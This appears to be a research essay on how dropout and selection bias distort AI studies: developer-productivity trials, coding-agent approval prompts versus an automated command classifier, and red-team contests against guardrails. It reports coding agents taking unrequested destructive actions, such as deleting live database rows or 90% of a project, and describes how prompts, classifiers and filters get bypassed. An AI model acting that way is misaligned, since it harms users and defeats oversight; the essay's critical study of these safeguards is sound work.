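METR's argument about the direction of the bias has a weakness, though. Developers withheld tasks on which they expected AI to help, and their expectations can be badly wrong. In the first trial, they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, but it increased their time by 19%. If they were equally wrong about the withheld tasks, including those tasks would not have revealed a large speed-up.

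Using METR's public data, the blogger TFD (2026) estimates in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* that AI made developers 6% faster overall. The estimate was 12% on tasks where developers had forecast that AI would save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. This suggests that the forecasts were somewhat informative, but TFD gives no margin of error and chose the one-hour cut-off partly because it produced a bigger difference.

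TFD then roughly adjusts for the missing tasks and developers. It assumes that half the tasks and half the developers are missing, that the missing tasks gain seven percentage points more than average, and that the missing developers gain at least as much as the most-helped developer in the trial, who was 25% faster. The combined estimate is a speed-up of about 20%. TFD's assumptions deliberately favour a high figure, and it does not present the estimate as a best guess.

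Assuming that half the tasks are missing probably goes too far. METR's figure of 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld *some* tasks, and they may have submitted most of what they had. But TFD estimates the gains on the missing tasks from tasks that developers were willing to submit, and a task that takes two hours with AI and 20 without would be far outside that range. The trial doesn't show which error is larger, so the 20% figure can't be treated as an upper limit or a correction.

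### What each redesign would cost

METR has considered six other ways to study the question. One is to run shorter, more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay, so that more people keep to the rules. This could be expensive. If 800 tasks took two hours each, the average in the first trial, paying developers would cost $240,000 at the old rate and $80,000 at the new one. A short experiment would also leave little room for long tasks, on which AI might save the most time.

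Another option is to give developers fixed tasks, so that they cannot withhold any, although they could still refuse to join or give up halfway. But fixed tasks are less realistic. Becker and colleagues point out that such tasks tend to be self-contained and need little knowledge of an existing project. They cite an earlier experiment in which AI made people 56% faster at building a very basic web server, a task that probably resembles much of what AI models see in training.

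METR could also randomly assign each developer to use AI on all tasks or on none. Developers would have less reason to choose tasks based on how they might be assigned, but more reason to decline to take part, since they could lose AI for the whole experiment. The results would also be less precise, because the 57 developers would be split into groups of about 28 and 29, and developers differ greatly in how fast they work.

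The remaining options do not require anyone to give up AI. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) asked how much more value they were creating with AI, rather than how much time it saved them. The two can differ because someone might use AI to build a dashboard they would never have made by hand. A survey won't put off people who refuse to work without AI, but respondents have to imagine what they would have done without it. Developers in the first trial had just worked both with and without AI, yet they thought it had saved them 20% of their time when it had slowed them down by 19%.

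Researchers can also examine records of how people use AI. METR (2026) did this for seven of its technical staff and estimated that they completed tasks between 1.5 and 13 times as fast with Claude Code. It treats this as a soft upper bound and thinks their overall productivity rose by much less. These records contain only tasks that people chose to do with AI, so the selection is the reverse of that in the trial, which lacked tasks that people would not do without AI.

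The last option is to test what AI agents can complete alone. This avoids losing developers who refuse to give up AI, although some of the human attempts that researchers use to set task lengths can also be missing. It also measures the agent's ability rather than how much faster a person works with AI.

### Two weeks without ChatGPT

A trial of giving up AI assistants had the opposite pattern of dropout. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States to go without AI assistants for either 14 days or one day. A browser extension blocked more than 30 AI services during the assigned period. Both groups answered surveys throughout the study, so the one-day group had almost as much survey work as the two-week group.

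| | Two weeks without AI | One day without AI |
|---|---|---|
| People assigned | 306 | 319 |
| Completed the final survey | 263 (85.9%) | 237 (74.3%) |
| Pay for completing all surveys | $22.25 | $22.25 |
| Bonus for staying off AI | $80 | $5.71 |
| Finishers who kept to the rule | 81% | 92% |

Zhao and colleagues chose a one-day control partly to keep dropout similar in the two groups, but the one-day group lost 82 people, nearly twice as many as the two-week group, despite having the easier assignment. Judging from the payment terms, the most likely reason is money. Both bonuses were based on a rate of $40 a week, so a participant could earn $102.25 in the two-week group but only $27.96 in the one-day group, for the same set of surveys. Because the length of the ban and the size of the bonus changed together, the trial cannot separate their effects.

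A completion rate of 86% does not show that most people would find it easy to give up AI. Nearly a fifth of the finishers in the two-week group broke the rule. Before assigning people to groups, Zhao and colleagues had also excluded anyone who would not give up AI for $40 a week. Of the 7,900 users they screened, 2,895 would accept that price, though some of the others may have failed to qualify for different reasons. The screening protects the comparison between the groups, but people who value AI at more than $40 a week are missing from both.

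Dropout after assignment could also affect the main finding that two weeks without AI reduced loneliness by 0.10 standard deviations relative to the control group. Lee's method would remove about 36 of the 263 finishers from the two-week group to match the control group's completion rate. For a rough estimate, suppose changes in loneliness follow a bell curve with half the standard deviation of loneliness itself. In the worst case, removing the 36 people whose loneliness fell most would then shrink the average reduction by about 0.13 standard deviations, enough to erase the effect.

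Zhao and colleagues instead used the earlier answers of people who later left in their main analysis, and ran a separate check that gave extra weight to finishers who resembled the leavers. The two methods gave similar estimates, which is reassuring only if the recorded answers explain who left.

Even Lee's method is hard to justify here, because its monotonicity assumption may well fail. The $80 probably kept some people in the study who would have dropped out if assigned to the control group, while the ban may have driven out others who would have stayed in that group.

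### Choosing people who will stay

Researchers can reduce dropout by recruiting people who are unlikely to leave. The 16 researchers Paskov and colleagues interviewed described this as a trade-off, because a carefully chosen sample can be easier to retain but is often smaller and represents fewer people. For its first trial, METR started with 51 interested developers and narrowed them to about 20 who had enough experience with their projects and were able to take part. If a trial with this much screening has low dropout, part of the reason may be that the screening had already excluded people who would have dropped out.

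Sometimes researchers cannot recruit the people whose behaviour they want to study. To test whether AI would help an attacker, they have to use stand-ins such as students or professionals, whose motives and limits differ from an attacker's. Similarly, one interviewee studied legal work with law students because practising lawyers were too expensive. Even if every participant stayed until the end, such studies would not show how an attacker or a practising lawyer would behave.

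People who dislike working without AI can also stay in the study and secretly use it. One interviewee expected cheating to be a much bigger problem in these experiments than in drug trials, where people in the control group usually can't get the drug. Becker and colleagues found forbidden AI use in three of 54 screen recordings and removed one developer for widespread cheating. Like refusals, cheating reduces any measured benefit of AI, because some of the comparison group's work was done with it. But cheaters count as having finished the study, so the completion rate can be high even when participants cheat.

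Higher pay doesn't necessarily solve this. Paskov and colleagues note that rewards can make a study more realistic by giving people a reason to do well, but that they also give the control group a reason to cheat. The interviewees suggested lending participants laptops that block AI tools, or holding an amnesty after the study so that people can admit to using AI without losing their pay. Researchers could then exclude the results of those who admit it, but this would also create missing data.

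One interviewee proposed studying products that companies release in stages, so that nobody has to be asked to give up a tool. If the order of release is unrelated to who would benefit, researchers can compare people who already have the tool with people who are still waiting for it. But people who have never had a tool have not built their work around it, so they may lose much less by waiting than existing users would lose by giving it up.

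A sudden ban gives a closer measure of that loss. *AIDev* (2026), a study of AI coding agents on GitHub, cites research estimating that productivity fell by 6.4% during a temporary regional restriction. People in the region could not decline to take part, but they could look for ways around the ban. Those who depended on AI most had the strongest reason to do so, and if many succeeded, the true loss from going without AI was greater than 6.4%.

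## Approval prompts in coding agents: users who switch them off

Programmers who already use a coding agent can avoid a safety measure by changing a setting, without having to turn down an experiment. The usual safeguard in these products is the approval prompt, which shows the user a proposed action and waits for a yes or no. The agent's maker can count how often users say no, but only for the users and actions that still get a prompt.

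The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic, which makes Claude Code, an agent that edits files and runs commands on the user's computer. In August 2026 Anthropic replaced prompts with automated review as the default on most of its plans. It justified the change with several comparisons in which the automated reviewer did much better than people. Each comparison covers a different set of people, sessions or commands.

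### Four ways to count the people who left

In Claude Code's Manual mode, the agent asks before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. Anthropic's documentation shows a prompt for running a project's tests, with four answers: yes, no, yes and "don't ask again", or yes and switch to automated review. After a user chooses "don't ask again", Claude Code runs that kind of command without asking in all later sessions on the same project. Permission to edit files without asking lasts only until the session ends.

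Users can also write standing rules themselves, which might cover anything from a single test command to every Python program. Or they can start a session in a mode that skips almost all prompts, which Anthropic calls "bypass permissions".

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives these figures:

| What Anthropic counted | Share |
|---|---|
| Permission prompts that users approved | 97% |
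| Active command-line users who had written a standing rule for shell commands | 49.5% |
| Users who had ever bypassed prompts or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command | 62% |
| Interactive sessions that started with prompts off | 25% |

The 62% includes users who once chose "don't ask again" for a test command and still see nearly every other prompt, so it is not the share who have switched the prompts off altogether. The 25% is a share of sessions, so a few heavy users could account for much of it.

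The figure for standing rules may be the most informative, because most of the rules are very broad. Anthropic reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% are nearly as permissive in practice, but it doesn't make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with a rule. If they are percentages of all active users, almost half of users have effectively waived the prompt for shell commands, at least in some projects. If they cover only users with a rule, about a quarter have. The share of users with a rule was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

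### Filtered users and filtered commands

Anthropic takes the 97% approval rate as a sign that many people click "yes" by reflex, noting that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes but only 3% of individual permission requests. But the button for rejecting a plan reads "No, keep planning" and lets the user say what to change, so many of those rejections may be an ordinary part of drafting a plan. People who ask for a plan may also be more careful to begin with.

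The approval rate depends on how carefully people read prompts, which users still see them, and which commands still trigger them. The last two factors can shift the rate in opposite directions. Suppose careful users reject 70% of the commands they don't want, hurried users reject 10%, and nobody rejects a command they do want. Each group sees 1,000 prompts, 100 of them for unwanted commands.

| What changes | Prompts | Rejections | Approval rate |
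|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 2,000 | 80 | 96% |
| Hurried users switch prompts off | 1,000 | 70 | 93% |
| Careful users switch prompts off | 1,000 | 10 | 99% |
| Standing rules cover 500 wanted commands in each group | 1,000 | 80 | 92% |
| Careful users leave, and rules cover 500 wanted commands for the rest | 500 | 10 | 98% |
| The agent proposes half as many unwanted commands | 2,000 | 40 | 98% |

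The approval rate ranges from 92% to 99%, although nobody in the example starts reading more or less carefully.

Both kinds of user have reasons to switch off approval prompts. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they handle permission requests. One, who reads each request before deciding, called the work exhausting. Another sometimes bypasses prompts from the start, because otherwise "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

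Prompts also cover only a selection of commands. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that Claude Code runs simple commands without asking if they only display text or files. If it asked about these too, the approval rate would almost certainly rise. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reports that the number of prompts fell by 84% when Anthropic added a sandbox, which limits the files and network connections a command can reach. A larger share of the remaining prompts probably concern actions that reach outside the sandbox, and these deserve more thought.

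Standing rules can exempt risky commands from approval prompts along with routine ones. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), an analysis of how agents ask for permission, warns that "always allow" choices reduce interruptions but silently widen what the user trusts the agent to do. The approval rate excludes every command that such a rule lets through, including dangerous ones.

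All this makes changes in the approval rate hard to interpret. In March 2026, Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* put the rate at 93%. By August it was 97%, so the rejection rate had fallen by more than half. Users may have become more careless, but over the same months Anthropic also introduced automated review, which gave people who disliked prompts an alternative, and standing rules became more common. Newer models may also have proposed fewer commands that users didn't want.

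If 10% of prompts are for unwanted commands, and users reject 70% of those and approve all other prompts, the approval rate is 93%. A rise to 97% could mean that users now reject only 30% of the unwanted commands. It could equally mean that they still reject 70%, but unwanted commands have fallen to about 4% of prompts. Anthropic would have to follow the same users on the same kinds of command to tell these two explanations apart, and it has published only the overall rates.

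### One dangerous command each

An approval rate also doesn't measure how many dangerous commands people let through, because nobody knows how many of the approved commands were dangerous. To find out, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured, and the dangerous command never ran. Anthropic then gave the same commands to its classifier, the AI model that reviews commands automatically.

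| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught 13.6% of the dangerous commands and the classifier caught 89%.

Anthropic says it hired 1,053 testers and reports a result for the same number. Either nobody left before the dangerous command appeared, or the figure covers only those who stayed long enough to see it. The article doesn't say how many people left early, but dropout can't plausibly explain the large gap between the testers and the classifier. If a fifth of those who started had left, the testers' true catch rate would be between 11% (if none of the leavers would have refused the command) and 31% (if all of them would have). For the testers to match the classifier, about 7,200 people would have had to leave, all of whom would have refused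 the command.

The testers' backgrounds and what they had to lose matter more. They worked in a test environment, not on their own projects. In the survey that Salerno and colleagues ran after their interviews, 82% of respondents said they were more likely to grant permission in a controlled or isolated environment. People may therefore be more careful with their own code than the testers were with the vendor's. But the testers may also have been more careful than usual because they knew about the evaluation. It is also unclear how closely they resemble Claude Code's users, because Anthropic calls them professional testers in its text but developers in its chart.

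The 13.6% applies to people who see the prompt. If a quarter of sessions have prompts off and dangerous commands are equally common in all sessions, people would catch only about 10% of those commands overall. Standing rules would lower that further. The earlier example of the 1,000 users needed the same adjustment.

Each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the average could hide large differences between people. Everyone might catch about one in seven such commands, or one person in seven might catch nearly all of them. In the second case, automated review would be worse for a careful minority. Anthropic acknowledged this in March, calling the classifier "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully approves every action by hand.

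Some outside evidence supports the finding that people approve too much. Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of agent actions and explicitly approved most of the actions that went too far. Rules they wrote in advance blocked even fewer of these actions than reviewing each action did. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) also accepts that automated review is better than constantly asking people to approve actions. He wants more independent confirmation of Anthropic's separate claims about resisting attackers who hide instructions in what an agent reads.

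### Fifty prompts later

The testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic attributes the drop to people losing focus, but no tester faced a dangerous command at both points, so the comparison is between different people.

Whether a tester reaches 50 prompts may depend on how they work. A tester who reads every command gets through fewer prompts in an hour than one who approves them at once, and a tester who gives up early gets through fewer still. Suppose half the testers are careful and catch 29% of dangerous commands, while the other half are quick and catch 5%. Early in the session, the average is 17%. If only the quick testers reach 50 prompts, the average falls to 5% even if no one gets tired.

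Anthropic doesn't say how the vendor chose when the dangerous command would appear, or how many testers fell into each part of the range. If no other group had a higher catch rate than the early group, the overall average of 13.6% means at most about 300 testers faced the command after 50 prompts. At a 5% catch rate, at most about 15 of them refused it.

The classifier caught about the same share of commands throughout the session, so the later commands were probably not much harder to recognise. It is plausible that users tire of prompts, since a third of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time. One interviewee recalled worrying about permissions at first, then seeing many similar requests: "So after that, I stopped caring." That describes a change within one person, which the experiment did not measure. In a fairer test,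 researchers would randomly choose the position of the dangerous command before each session and count everyone who stopped before reaching it.

### Which sessions Anthropic graded

Anthropic also compared harm under manual approval and automated review in real sessions from May and June 2026. Its safety systems had flagged these sessions for review, and the accounts had agreed to share their data for training and analysis. An AI model graded how severe any harm was and how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a company's live database, appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review.

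These rates are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how often the safety systems flag each kind of session. Suppose there were 100,000 sessions of each kind, and the systems flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 3,000 automatic ones. The published rates would then imply serious harm in 63 manual sessions and 72 automatic ones, which would make automated review slightly more dangerous per session. If the systems flagged automatic sessions less often than manual ones, automated review's advantage would be greater than the published rates suggest. Anthropic did not publish the number of flagged sessions or the total number of sessions.

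Users also chose their mode, because automated review was still optional at the time. Those who chose automated review may have been more skilled, which would make it look safer. They may also have given the agent longer and riskier tasks, which would make it look more dangerous. The same problem affects Anthropic's finding that users of automated review on business plans submit about 25% more code changes. Switching the default for randomly chosen accounts would have made the two groups comparable.

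In some Manual sessions, the harmful command may also never have produced a prompt because a standing rule already allowed it. Claude Code ignores the broadest of these rules during automated review but follows them in Manual mode. Counting such sessions makes sense when choosing the default mode, since many users have such rules. But the 6.3% would then combine harmful commands that people saw and approved with ones they never saw.

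### Harms that somebody noticed

When Anthropic introduced automated review in March, it reported a test on 52 harmful actions that Claude had attempted in real sessions. An employee had refused each action at the time, or someone had flagged it afterwards. The classifier missed 17% of the 52 actions. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%.

This test set could include only harmful actions that someone had noticed, and the August experiment suggests that the classifier catches those more often than unnoticed ones. In that experiment, it blocked 96% of the commands that testers refused and 88% of those they approved. If Anthropic had tested it only on refused commands, it would have scored 96% instead of 89%. The March miss rate of 17% may therefore underestimate the rate for all harmful actions, including those nobody noticed.

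The August experiment avoids this problem by planting the dangerous commands, so each one is counted whether or not anyone notices it. But planted commands can be easier to recognise than real ones, and Anthropic describes those in the experiment as clearly dangerous. In the March test, the classifier often identified an action as risky but wrongly classed it as something the user had agreed to. A command with no connection to the user's request would rarely cause that mistake.

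### Watching instead of approving

Users who switch off approval prompts may still be watching the agent. The main evidence comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026). Users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the figure is over 40%. More experienced users also interrupt Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among users with around ten sessions. (A turn runs from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic concludes that experienced users are shifting from approving each action to intervening when something goes wrong.

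However, only users who keep using Claude Code reach 750 sessions. The data cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by the time of the report had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have worked differently from the start. Suppose a fifth of new users always skip approval and the rest never do. If those who skip it are three times as likely to reach 750 sessions, they will make up 43% of those who do, even though nobody has changed their habits.

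The rise in interruptions could come from the same kind of selection. Anthropic gives other possible reasons. Experienced users may take on harder tasks, and new users start with manual approval because it is the default. Anthropic could check for selection by looking at how the people who reached 750 sessions behaved in their first ten.

Most interruptions may also have little to do with safety. Anthropic used Claude to sort 500,000 of them by reason. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), and next most often because Claude was slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Developers describe a similar pattern. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 people who use coding agents. Of these, 65% said they step in when the agent misunderstands the task, and 34% when it is about to run a risky or destructive command.

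The argument that watching replaces approving also requires that the developers who watch the agent are the ones who have stopped reading prompts. In the survey, 57% of developers said they watch the agent's output and intervene when needed, and 64% said they often approve at least one kind of action without close review. Wu and colleagues did not test whether these are the same people, and they propose this as a question for later research.

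They looked for other ways developers might compensate for giving agents more freedom and found none. Greater autonomy was associated with less careful approval in 48 of 77 comparisons, and with greater use of other safeguards in none of 110. Developers who carefully review the agent's code are only slightly more careful about its actions. Among them, 61% often approve some kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers.

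The survey covers only current users of coding agents, so it leaves out anyone who gave them up because the prompts were tiresome or because an agent destroyed their work. Wu and colleagues also reduced 583 submissions to 203, mostly by excluding 251 completed in under 13 minutes. Many of those were probably careless or fraudulent, but any genuine developers among them rushed through the survey and may rush through approval prompts too. If so, the true share who approve without close review is higher than 64%.

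### With the prompts off

Interviews show that people who switch off approval prompts can also stop overseeing the agent. The practitioner who complained to Salerno and colleagues about clicking every ten seconds described his or her approach to supervision as "just hope it does the right thing". Another finds individual requests easy to understand but is no longer sure what the agent is doing once prompts are off. Others use different safeguards. One lets the agent write tests with little supervision, but only inside a single working directory.

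The survey shows a similar mixture. Of the 107 practitioners who answered the questions about permissions, 69% said they interrupt, redirect or stop the agent when necessary, and 40% said they let it run with little active monitoring. The percentages total more than 100%, so some said they do both, presumably on different tasks.

Eight more people took the survey but skipped those questions because they said they had never noticed an agent asking for permission. Some of them may have had prompts off from the beginning. About 21% of the 107 who answered said they approve requests by default. Counting all eight in that group would raise the figure to 26%.

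Anthropic acknowledged in May that watching an agent and interrupting it is also "fallible", because it works only if users are technical and attentive enough to notice when the agent goes off track. It expects this to become harder as agents write more ambitious commands and people run several agents at once.

In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026) collected 290 public reports of coding agents misusing files, covering 13 products. They judged that user review, or the lack of it, contributed to 105 of these cases. In 80 of the 105, the user had let the agent act without prompts. One user had turned off deletion protection so that the agent could remove duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

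Those 80 cases are 28% of the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start with prompts off. This similarity doesn't show that skipping prompts is about as safe as keeping them, because the reports cover many products over two years and include security flaws that had not yet harmed anyone. They also contain only problems that somebody noticed and chose to publish. In cases where Zhong and colleagues could tell when the user became aware of the harm, 83% of users had noticed immediately. In the 8% of cases where the affected user never noticed, a security researcher reported the problem. Someone who has stopped watching the agent is less likely to notice harm, so reports probably miss more of the harm done with prompts off.

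### Who still gets a prompt

When Anthropic changed the default in August, people who had already chosen another mode kept it, although some were asked once whether they wanted to switch. The change therefore mainly affected people who had never touched the setting, most of whom would still have been seeing prompts. People who had made bypassing their default had the most to gain, because their alternative to the classifier was no review at all, but they had to agree to the change. Some companies did move people to automated review. Anthropic says that Gusto adopted it because prompts were pushing its engineers to bypass checks entirely.

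By November, Anthropic's documentation listed automated review as the default mode for new versions of Claude Code on every plan. Most people who still see regular prompts have chosen Manual mode or belong to an organisation that requires it. Other users see prompts after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or 20 in one session. Because these prompts follow repeated blocks, a 97% approval rate for them would be far more worrying than the same rate was in August.

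## Red-team contests and bounties: testers who stop trying

Companies also test safeguards through red-teaming, in which paid contractors or volunteers in a public contest try to make an AI system fail. Bounty programmes pay outsiders for each flaw they find that the programme accepts. Many of these testers can stop whenever they like, and a frustrating safeguard gives them a reason to quit.

Interpreting a contest's result therefore requires knowing how many people took part and how long they tried. A report that nobody broke a filter is weak evidence that the filter is secure if nobody spent more than an hour on it. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods. Some gave testers thirty minutes and others two weeks, and some required no expertise while others recruited licensed professionals.

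### Ninety-eight per cent of whom?

*Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports on a ten-day contest with 504 registrants. It counts 217 of them as active because they solved at least one challenge. Of those 217, 34.1% finished the last challenge, which is about 15% of all registrants.

The choice of denominator matters even more for the first challenge. About 98% of active participants solved it, and Bozdemir and colleagues conclude that simple bypasses were "nearly universal". But someone who tried the first challenge, failed and stopped doesn't count as active, so the definition excludes most of the people who could have lowered the figure. Among all registrants, 42% solved it. The success rate among people who tried is between the two, depending on how many of the 287 registrants not counted as active made an attempt.

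Records of attempts at the last challenge show that 170 of the 217 active participants started it and 74 finished, a success rate of 44% among those who started. The 47 who never started had all solved fewer than ten of the 11 challenges. Another 46 participants with fewer than ten solves did try, and only one succeeded. If the 47 had tried and done equally well, they would have added about one success, so the share of all active participants who finished, 34%, describes the group better than 44% does.

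### Nineteen hundred hours

Suppose 100 testers attack a filter. Sixty quit after 5 hours without finding a flaw, and the other 40 work 40 hours each and find 10 flaws in total. All 100 testers together spent 300 + 1,600 = 1,900 hours, or 190 hours per flaw. If everyone had stayed for 40 hours, the total would have been 4,000 hours, but the number of flaws would depend on what the quitters would have found.

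| If the 60 quitters had stayed and... | Total flaws | Hours per flaw |
|---|---|---|
| found nothing | 10 | 400 |
| matched the average rate (one per 190 hours) | about 21 | 190 |
| matched the 40 who stayed (one per 160 hours) | about 23 | 173 |

The quitters found no flaws, but that doesn't settle which row is right. At the average rate, a group of 60 people working 5 hours each would find none about one time in five. A tester who finds a flaw early also has a reason to continue, so those who quit will tend to have found nothing even if they are as skilled as the rest.

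Medical researchers often use survival analysis, which estimates how long something takes to happen, when people leave a study early. Someone who leaves at hour 5 counts toward the estimate for those five hours. After that, the standard methods assume that the person would have fared like those who remained.

Suppose ten different testers found the ten flaws, all after the fifth hour. The method then counts only the 40 people still testing, ten of whom succeed, so it estimates that 25% of testers can find a flaw within 40 hours. This assumes that 15 of the 60 quitters would also have succeeded, which would be reasonable if a power cut had sent them home. But if they left because they had run out of ideas, and would in fact have found nothing, the true figure is 10%.

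Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003), in *Survival Analysis Part IV*, call this informative censoring and warn that it is hard to detect. One check they suggest is to calculate the result twice, assuming the best possible outcome for everyone who left and then the worst. Here that produces a range from 10% to 70%, too wide to be much use. They note that the check works best when few people have left, which is also when the bias is small.

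They also describe methods for competing risks, which would treat giving up as a separate outcome. By hour 40, 10% of the testers have found a flaw, 60% have given up and 30% have done neither. These figures require no guess about what the quitters would have found, but they measure only the share of testers who find a flaw before giving up, under this contest's pay and rules.

Another option is weighting, which *A survival guide for drug survival studies in dermatology* describes for patients who leave a study early. A company could base the weights on testers' experience and progress so far, but it would have no record of whether a tester felt the next 35 hours would be wasted.

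Automated testers don't get bored, and 190 of the 228 works in the review by Feffer and colleagues describe automated approaches. Software that makes a fixed number of attempts stops at the same point regardless of its results, so the stopping point introduces no bias. Some setups instead stop when further attempts no longer improve the results, which resembles a person giving up and can cause the same bias.

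### Ten out of forty, or none at all

A company might report that a quarter of its persistent testers found a flaw. An ordinary attacker may be more like the 60 testers who quit. If so, the figure makes the attack look easier than it would be for most people.

Organisers sometimes select successful testers on purpose. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that was open to any adult living in the United States and enrolled 457 people. The organisers then chose testers from the 30 highest scorers for a second exercise, held in person at a security conference. This is a sensible way to find more flaws, but a success rate from the second exercise would be weak evidence about the other 427 people.

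The opposite error occurs when the best testers leave first. Skilled testers probably have more offers elsewhere, and bounty hunters may prefer a new programme to one where others have already reported the easy flaws. A new model or filter might bring them back.

A month with few reports in an old programme may therefore mean only that good researchers have gone elsewhere. Suppose that five of the 60 quitters were experts who could each find one flaw per 50 hours, that nobody else could find any, and that the experts left after 5 hours each for better-paid work. They would have worked 25 hours in total, with a 61% chance of finding nothing. If they found nothing, the company could truthfully report 1,900 hours of testing with no flaws found. Had the experts stayed for 40 hours each, they would have found four flaws on average.

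Paying only for results makes this worse, because a stronger safeguard lowers what a tester can expect to earn per hour. Good testers may quit before they have tested the safeguard properly. In *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*, Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025) combine bounty hunters, who earn money only when they succeed, with contractors, who receive a flat wage plus a bonus. The wage gives contractors a reason to keep trying through a long stretch of failure.

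Clymer and colleagues recognise that contractors may still get bored and stop looking for new attacks. They propose removing those who perform much worse than the others, which they expect to motivate the rest. This also leaves a more skilled team, so the safeguard will look easier to beat than it would be for a typical contractor. That error is safer for a company worried about underestimating risk.

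### When giving up is the point

Some safety claims concern only the most determined attackers. If a company claims that nobody can break its filter, a single success refutes the claim, however many other testers gave up. For claims like this, the testers who persist are the right people to study. Their results can also matter for ordinary attackers, since one person who finds a reliable method can post it online for everyone else.

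Clymer and colleagues use a version of this reasoning in their safety case, a structured argument that a system's risk is acceptably low. They require red-team members to be more skilled, on average, than the novice attackers they stand in for, to be well paid, and to have at least the same resources. If such a team needs months to get past the safeguards, novices should need at least as long. But the 40 people who stay for 40 hours may have the most free time rather than the most skill, and the argument fails if the most skilled testers were among the 60 who left.

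A safeguard can also work by making misuse so slow that people abandon it, in which case giving up is the intended outcome. Clymer and colleagues build a model around this idea. Experts estimate how an attacker's chance of success grows with time spent, first with no AI and then with an unprotected model. The red team measures how much time the safeguards add. Experts also estimate how long would-be attackers are willing to keep trying. The model combines these as:

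**expected harm = number of attempts × damage per success × average chance of success**

The average is over attackers who differ in patience. The risk the AI adds is this expected harm minus the expected harm if nobody had access to the AI.

In a simplified example, 100 people want to carry out a harmful project that takes 4 weeks with an unprotected model. Fifty of them would spend at most 3 weeks on it, 30 would spend up to 10 weeks and 20 would spend up to 30. Without safeguards, the last two groups would finish, which is 50 people. If a contest's results suggest that the safeguards add 8 weeks, the project would take 12 weeks and only 20 people would finish, so the safeguards would appear to deter 30. But if that estimate is too high because the best testers left early, and the safeguards add only 4 weeks, the project takes 8 weeks and the safeguards deter none of the 50.

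Testers' quitting is not evidence of deterrence, because a tester may leave for a programme that pays better, while an attacker may have a grudge and plenty of time. The model therefore uses expert judgement to estimate attackers' patience, and uses the red team only to measure the added time. The expert estimates could also be badly wrong.

Clymer and colleagues also keep account bans from driving testers out of the evaluation. Bans may put off real attackers, but testers who keep losing their accounts would spend less time looking for flaws. In the main test, testers therefore learn when they would have been banned and receive a time penalty on their score, but they can continue. A separate team works out how long it would take to get around a ban.

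Effort is already a prominent measure of safeguard strength. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, gives a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to break the safeguards of two models released six months apart.

### Who turns up

The absence of people who never hear about a contest also limits what its result can show, even though they haven't dropped out. In 2023 a public red-teaming contest at DEF CON, a hacking conference in Las Vegas, drew more than 2,200 people over two and a half days. Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages* reports 17,469 conversations, or about eight per person. The organisers had brought in 220 community college students and people from other groups that seldom take part in such testing.

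*To Err is AI* (McGregor, Ettinger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the following year's event had 495 participants, who prepared 200 flaw reports. CSET (2024), a research centre at Georgetown University, says participants now had to show that their inputs were statistically likely to produce bad outputs, whereas a single bad answer had been enough in 2023. The higher standard may have put some people off, but the 2023 event also had far more publicity, including a partnership with the White House.

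In 2024, the tools affected who succeeded. The organisers had intended a simple web interface as a warm-up before participants moved on to submitting reports through code. Most of the reports they accepted relied on the web interface, because it took much less effort. If they had offered only submission through code, some of the participants who used the web interface would probably have given up, and the model would have looked more reliable.

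One participant, a security engineer, grew frustrated when the judges kept rejecting his single examples of bad behaviour. The judges then introduced $50 awards for interesting single examples, alongside $500 for evidence of a systematic flaw. McGregor and colleagues believe that without the early $50 payments he "would not have persisted". He later won an award for the best body of work and earned $2,350, nearly a third of the $7,400 the event paid out.

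Where testers live can determine which kinds of harm a contest finds. *Adversarial Nibbler Challenge* (Aroyo and Smith-Loud, 2024) describes an online contest to find innocent-looking requests that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. Anyone could register, but over 70% of first-round participants were in North America and Europe, and none were in Africa. Google then held events in Ghana and Nigeria, and 83 of the 111 second-round participants came from sub-Saharan Africa. They found problems with local slang and with requests that mixed English and African languages. Some considered a picture of a cat's eye potentially unsafe because people locally associate cats with witchcraft, a problem the first-round testers could easily have missed.

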